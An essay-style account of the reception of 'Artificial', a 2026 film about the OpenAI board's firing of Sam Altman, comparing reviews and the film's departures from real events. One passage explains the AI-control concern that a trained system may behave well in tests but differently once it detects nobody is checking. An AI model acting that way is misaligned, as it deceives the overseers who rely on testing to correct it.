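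The accusations closely match the main charges in Sutskever's memo. The film departs from the evidence by making product safety part of the quarrel, since WilmerHale's lawyers ruled it out as a cause of the firing. Rich and Guadagnino didn't invent this version, which Hinton also holds. In October 2024, just after winning the Nobel Prize, the real Hinton said he was proud that a former student had fired Altman, whom he described as much less concerned with safety than with profit. Hinton had not been at OpenAI, so his remark shows how people worried about AI understood the firing, not what the directors said to each other.

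A single climactic showdown also compresses days of bargaining. Neon released its second trailer on 18 November 2026. The plot summary in Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI’s Sam Altman in trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* mentions a backlash from employees and investors, so the film probably includes them. But Microsoft's offer to hire the whole company affected the outcome more than Altman's charm did, and that offer is hard to show on screen.

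Two reviewers, Wales and The A.V. Club's Monica Castillo, say that the film's Sutskever cannot lie, even with the company's future at stake. The trait suits a tragic hero, but it poorly describes how the firing happened, since the real Sutskever hid both his memo and the board's discussions from Altman.

Wales finds a mood of "what have I done?" in the film's Sutskever towards the end and compares it to *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's film about the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. On that reading, the character regrets the technology. Within a week of Altman's firing, the real Sutskever said he regretted his part in it.

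### Where the film puts the danger

*Artificial* focuses on the people developing AI rather than on a rogue machine. Cheshire writes that the film predicts neither utopia nor dystopia, and that it makes a strong case that personality, ego and conflicting agendas shape how AI enters the world. ScreenAnarchy, which liked the film much less, also took it to argue that the dangers of AI come from the moral failures of the people who made it. In Ryan's reading (*In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, 2026), the technology threatens to make everyone obsolete, and the trouble is that a "dirtbag party boy" is in charge of it. Gohil was most disturbed that the experts couldn't agree on the risks or on who should have the last word.

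A company can run excellent safety tests and still be dangerous if its chief executive misreports the results. The real board's complaints about safety were about this kind of misreporting. If nobody outside a few companies can check what those companies are doing, the honesty of the people inside them matters a great deal.

The real Sutskever was frightened not only by the character of those in charge but also by the difficulty of controlling AI itself. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well. They don't write its goals down, so they can't look them up afterwards, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently once circumstances change or it detects that nobody is checking. Supervision is even harder when the system is more capable than its supervisors. In July 2023, four months before the firing, OpenAI set up a team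 under Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike to work on this problem, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Replacing Altman would not have solved the problem, because even an honest and careful chief executive would face it.

Little of this seems to come across on screen. The A.V. Club says the science is secondary to the human drama, and Yorke says audiences get only broad strokes. Cheshire admired the script's authenticity but thought its "flurries of tech jargon" might overwhelm people. Wales, who doesn't follow technology or use ChatGPT, understood little of the technical talk, but she did learn that the characters can't control their AI, that it is becoming smarter than people and that it can spread misinformation and manipulate its users. So a viewer who knows nothing about the field can learn that controlling AI is a problem, though probably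 not why it is difficult.

The film comes closest to the technical worry about AI through a metaphor. Bogen writes that it portrays AI as an extension of ambition, relentlessly pursuing objectives without hesitation or compassion, both of which Altman and Musk also see as obstacles. Safety researchers have long feared a machine that pursues a goal and disregards everything its makers forgot to specify. But the film attributes AI's ruthlessness to its makers' character, while the researchers fear that kind people could build a ruthless machine by accident.

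### The bunker

Neon's advertising is less restrained than the film Cheshire describes. In the September teaser, Altman drives to an isolated compound and walks down icy blue corridors lined with automatic weapons. The A.V. Club's *Andrew Garfield plots the fall of countries in the Artificial teaser* quotes him promising that "Countries will fall" and "Industries are gonna collapse", and saying, "We've opened Pandora's Box together." These are a character's predictions, and nothing in the reviews suggests that the film shows them coming true. The official synopsis released with the second trailer is calmer, describing a two-decade arms race and a battle over who should control the technology.

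Altman had seen only a trailer when *Vanity Fair* asked him about the film in an interview published around the time of the premiere. "I don't think they're going for accuracy," he said, in remarks that Stern quotes. "They're trying to make a good movie and maybe it will be good." He made an exception for Garfield's walk, which he had seen during the shoot. He went out for coffee one morning and found Garfield on his street, dressed like him and carrying the same type of backpack, and they waved but never spoke.

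Altman's one specific correction was about the compound. "There's no bunker with firearms on the wall," he said, though he admitted to a "survivalist mindset" and said that his ranch could run off-grid. The scene exaggerates preparations he has described himself. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and a big piece of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast, that he could fly to.

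## How critics and the AI world have received the film

Most of the critics who reviewed *Artificial* in its first week liked it. Its score on Rotten Tomatoes, a site that collects reviews, was 92% from 12 reviews on 6 October, the day after the premiere, and 95% from 19 reviews by 8 October. The score is the percentage of reviews the site marks as favourable, so 95% means that 18 of the 19 were favourable. It doesn't measure how much those critics liked the film.

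Individual grades varied more. Nicolas Rapold of the *Financial Times* gave the film four stars out of five and called it "compulsive viewing", while Eli Friedberg of *Slant* gave it two and a half out of four. *'Artificial' Reviews Are In* (Stern, 2026) quotes Clayton Davis of *Variety*, who called it Guadagnino's "best film in a decade", and *The Guardian*, which gave it three stars out of five and found it "genuinely chilling" in places but "muddled". *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (Zacharek, 2026) describes it as despairing but exhilarating. Later reviews were also mixed. One Mann's Movies gave it four stars out of five after the London festival but complained that it "goes for jugular but misses", and Duffy (2026) wrote in *Film Review* in late November that it is powerful but leaves a sour taste.

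Before most of the praise had appeared, Olga Artemyeva of ScreenAnarchy thought critics would approve of the film almost regardless of its quality, because this time Guadagnino was angry at something that nearly everyone fears. There is some truth in this. Matt Neglia of Next Best Picture called *Artificial* possibly "the most urgently relevant film of our time", which praises the subject as much as the director. But critics who liked the film also wrote at length about the acting and camerawork, and a frightening subject doesn't explain why they would admire those.

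### How hard the film is on the industry

Cheshire wrote that *Artificial* "doesn't come across as an indictment" of the forces producing AI. He saw it as an engaging and sometimes quite funny portrait of one part of Silicon Valley. Monica Castillo of The A.V. Club found it scathing and said it was easy to see why it might have upset people at Amazon.

Castillo and Cheshire disagree less than it sounds. Castillo's evidence is mostly about Altman, whom the film treats as a man who bet everything on speed over safety. She sees this in the lighting too, with California sunshine that keeps making characters squint, Altman most of all, as if Guadagnino and his cinematographer were shining a light on backroom deals. Cheshire is about as harsh on Altman, calling the character a "quasi-sociopath" and asking whether people really want the planet's future in his hands. Both critics could be right if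 the film is hard on Altman and easier on the business around him.

The reviewer for *Screen International* seems to have noticed something similar and objected to it more. According to Stern's summary, the review called the film "surprisingly toothless" and complained that the screenplay offers no real insight into the people who make the technology. *The Hollywood Reporter* saw the film as a broader attack. mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026) quotes the *Reporter*'s view that the film shows integrity and caution repeatedly "sacrificed on the holy altar of finance". That criticism applies to the whole system of investment that OpenAI came to depend on, and it is the best support among the reviews for calling the film an indictment.

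### People or caricatures

Critics divide most sharply over whether the film's characters seem human. Adams, one of its warmest admirers, finds them horrible and tragic, but human. He calls the film a "bright and brilliant farce" about men who never grew up, and thinks Guadagnino disguised a horror story as a 2000s teen comedy, full of cargo shorts, hoodies and keg parties. To him, the silliness makes it feel true, because the real industry has become so absurd that a solemn film would have failed to capture it. He was also impressed by how physical the film feels for a story about people who live inside their own heads, citing the awkward hugs, the grabbed necks and the noise of men slurping green juice.

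Artemyeva saw hardly any of that humanity. Her main objection is that a film about the moral failures of AI's makers shows very few genuine interactions between them. She sees the same problem in Guadagnino's *After the Hunt*, which she says was also set in a simplified world where right and wrong were obvious. She says Rich makes supposedly clever characters in *Artificial* stupid so that nobody can miss the message, and that Guadagnino's stylistic flourishes overwhelm the story. Her only concession is that the film is slightly more focused than his last one.

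Adams can forgive the film's exaggeration because he sees it as a farce, but Artemyeva wanted a drama about flawed people. Critics also disagree about Sutskever, though the film plays him fairly straight. Cheshire thought Yura Borisov gave the film's most focused and realistic performance, and Castillo thought he kept a kind of innocence that gave the character depth. Artemyeva thought Sutskever began as a milder Sheldon Cooper, the socially awkward physicist in *The Big Bang Theory*, and ended as a personification of idealism, for which she blames the script, not Borisov. Her complaint is serious because so much of the film depends on Sutskever.

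Critics also disagreed about the film's portrayal of Altman. The A.V. Club described Garfield's version as a manipulative Bond villain, and Adams called him "serpentine, hilarious and horrific in equal measure". Artemyeva liked the film least of these critics but found its Altman more human than the others did. She credited Garfield with making a convincing person of a figure the script leaves obscure, and wrote that his charm is superficial but so natural that viewers can't help wanting him to love them.

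Critics disagree about whether the film's Altman is a liar. *The Hollywood Reporter* described him as completely dishonest, telling people how much he likes them and betraying them behind their backs. Cheshire also found him duplicitous. But Yorke wrote that among the film's many grifters only Altman is consistent, and that "he never feigns benevolence". Since OpenAI's board fired the real Altman for a lack of candour, showing him as someone who never pretended would defend him, though Yorke, who calls him diabolical, plainly didn't mean it that way. Perhaps Garfield plays the deceit so openly that the audience always knows what Altman is up to, even when the other characters don't.

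### Musk and the tone

Cheshire pictured the cast as a semicircle, with Borisov's realism at one end, Ike Barinholtz's Musk at the other, and Garfield in between, borrowing from both. He thought Barinholtz "so broad it almost doesn't work". Artemyeva found this Musk jarring, and said the writing drops all pretence of nuance and turns into a sketch from *Saturday Night Live*, where Rich used to work. Yorke thought Barinholtz was hysterical.

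How much this matters depends on what kind of film *Artificial* is, and the critics disagree about that too. A cartoon Musk would suit the farce that Adams describes. He ought to spoil the "straight-faced horror film" that Yorke describes, but she enjoyed him. *The Guardian* described a "tonal jumble", and the critics' differing accounts suggest that this is fair, whether or not the jumble is a fault.

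Critics disagreed less about the film's pace. Cheshire thought the rush of jargon helped immerse viewers, and he expected the story to engross newcomers as easily as people who had followed the news. Wales, a newcomer to the story, struggled more with the technical talk. Castillo liked the speed, and said the sharp cuts and the shots in which people move at different rates added energy to events that were already escalating. She was less keen on Damon Albarn's score, which sounded to her like a funeral dirge, though she granted that it makes the characters seem to be sitting on a bomb.

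### The comparison with *The Social Network*

Nearly every reviewer brings up *The Social Network*, David Fincher's 2010 film about the founding of Facebook. Both films are about a young technology company whose founders fall out, and both feature Garfield, who earned a Golden Globe nomination for playing Eduardo Saverin, the co-founder whom Mark Zuckerberg pushes aside. Joshua Rothkopf of the *Los Angeles Times* called *Artificial* a "spiritual sequel" to Fincher's film. He also compared its vision to that of *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film in which a defence computer takes control of the world, although the villains in *Artificial* are all people.

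Yorke accepts the comparison with Fincher's *The Social Network* because neither film is much about its technology. She thinks both get their tension from the relationships inside a business, which she likes. Artemyeva agrees that Guadagnino and Rich were aiming for the same thing but thinks the result is closer to *The Social Reckoning*, the new Facebook film by Aaron Sorkin, who wrote *The Social Network*. In her view, both new films neglect their characters and rely on righteous anger at careless corporations. *Consequence*, which gave *Artificial* a B, thought it no better than other true stories about Silicon Valley.

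Ryan thinks the comparison with *The Social Network* makes sense up to a point, since both films are about technology and feature Garfield, but he sees their central characters as different. He argues that Fincher almost revered his Zuckerberg, who was no hero but was human, driven by the feeling that other people looked down on him. Altman reminded Ryan more of the swindling stockbroker in Martin Scorsese's *The Wolf of Wall Street*. In a footnote, Ryan says that defenders of Scorsese's film believe it exposes its characters as losers, but he remembers them spending most of it dancing on yachts. He now half thinks the film is stronger for showing that such people get away with it. *Artificial* also has slow-motion parties and a schemer who wins, so some viewers may well like Altman more than Guadagnino intended.

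### Why reviewers found it timely

Dennis Lim, who runs programming at the New York festival, introduced the premiere by telling the audience that "we are already in a threshold period" and that people needed to understand how they got there. Several critics had their own reasons to agree. Ryan said he was fairly certain that OpenAI was why he no longer had a full-time job. Adams began his review by describing a fifty-foot bronze statue of Prometheus, who stole fire in Greek myth, that an art collective had just put up near Musk's base in Texas, apparently in earnest.

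Cheshire's example was a public warning about AI from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon issued it about a month before the premiere. In the passage Cheshire quotes, Coxon said that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. Cheshire says the statement reverberated worldwide and thinks it might make *Artificial* "the most important dramatic movie of 2026". He left the premiere wishing the film could open the next day.

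Coxon was reporting private conversations, which outsiders can't check, and people can sincerely fear something that never happens. But his statement understandably stuck in a critic's mind at this film, because Coxon accused AI's leaders of saying one thing in public and another in private, and Altman's colleagues accuse him of much the same habit on screen. Cheshire says the film makes no predictions, however, so a viewer who has heard Coxon's warning about extinction will have in mind a danger that Guadagnino hardly depicts.

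Yorke liked *Artificial* a good deal, but its topical theme felt tired to her by the time she saw it. She counted it as one of four films released within weeks of each other about dangerous men who seek power over the public, along with *The Social Reckoning*, Danny Boyle's *Ink* and Lance Oppenheim's *Primetime*.

### Reactions from people in AI

Altman's younger brother Jack, a partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, responded within hours to the first teaser, which runs just over a minute and came out on 8 September. Ray (2026) reports in *Sam Altman’s Brother Shares Blunt Reaction to Andrew Garfield in ‘Artificial’ Trailer* that he joked on X that nothing would please him more than a "feature length film making fun of my brother", and takes the post as a sign that he wasn't impressed. Jack posted four weeks before anyone saw the film at a festival, and Sam Altman had also seen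 only a trailer when he gave his opinion. Stern notes that Garfield has since disputed Altman's story that the two of them crossed paths during the shoot, so the only support for it now is Altman's word.

Neither brother's comments are a verdict on the finished film. The critics have seen it, but most of them know OpenAI only from the news. When Cheshire praises the script's authenticity, or *The Hollywood Reporter* calls the film "notably faithful", they mean that it matches what they have read. Sutskever, Murati or Toner could say whether it resembles what happened, and a comment from any of them would be better evidence of that than the reviews.

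### Awards

Neon is selling *Artificial* as an awards film. LaineyGossip discussed its awards chances in September, based on the teaser, and Duffy's review calls it an Oscar contender. Cheshire sees the Christmas Day opening as part of Neon's Oscar strategy and expects Borisov to receive the most praise.

The plan has a recent precedent in Josh Safdie's *Marty Supreme*, which the distributor A24 unveiled at a surprise screening at the New York festival in 2025 and released at Christmas. The film grossed nearly $200 million worldwide and earned several Oscar nominations, including best picture. Cheshire says its success reportedly encouraged other distributors to hold premieres in New York, and the festival had seven world premieres this year. The next Oscar nominations come out in January.

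*Artificial* has not opened, so there are no box-office figures and no evidence yet that it has affected public opinion of Altman, OpenAI or AI.
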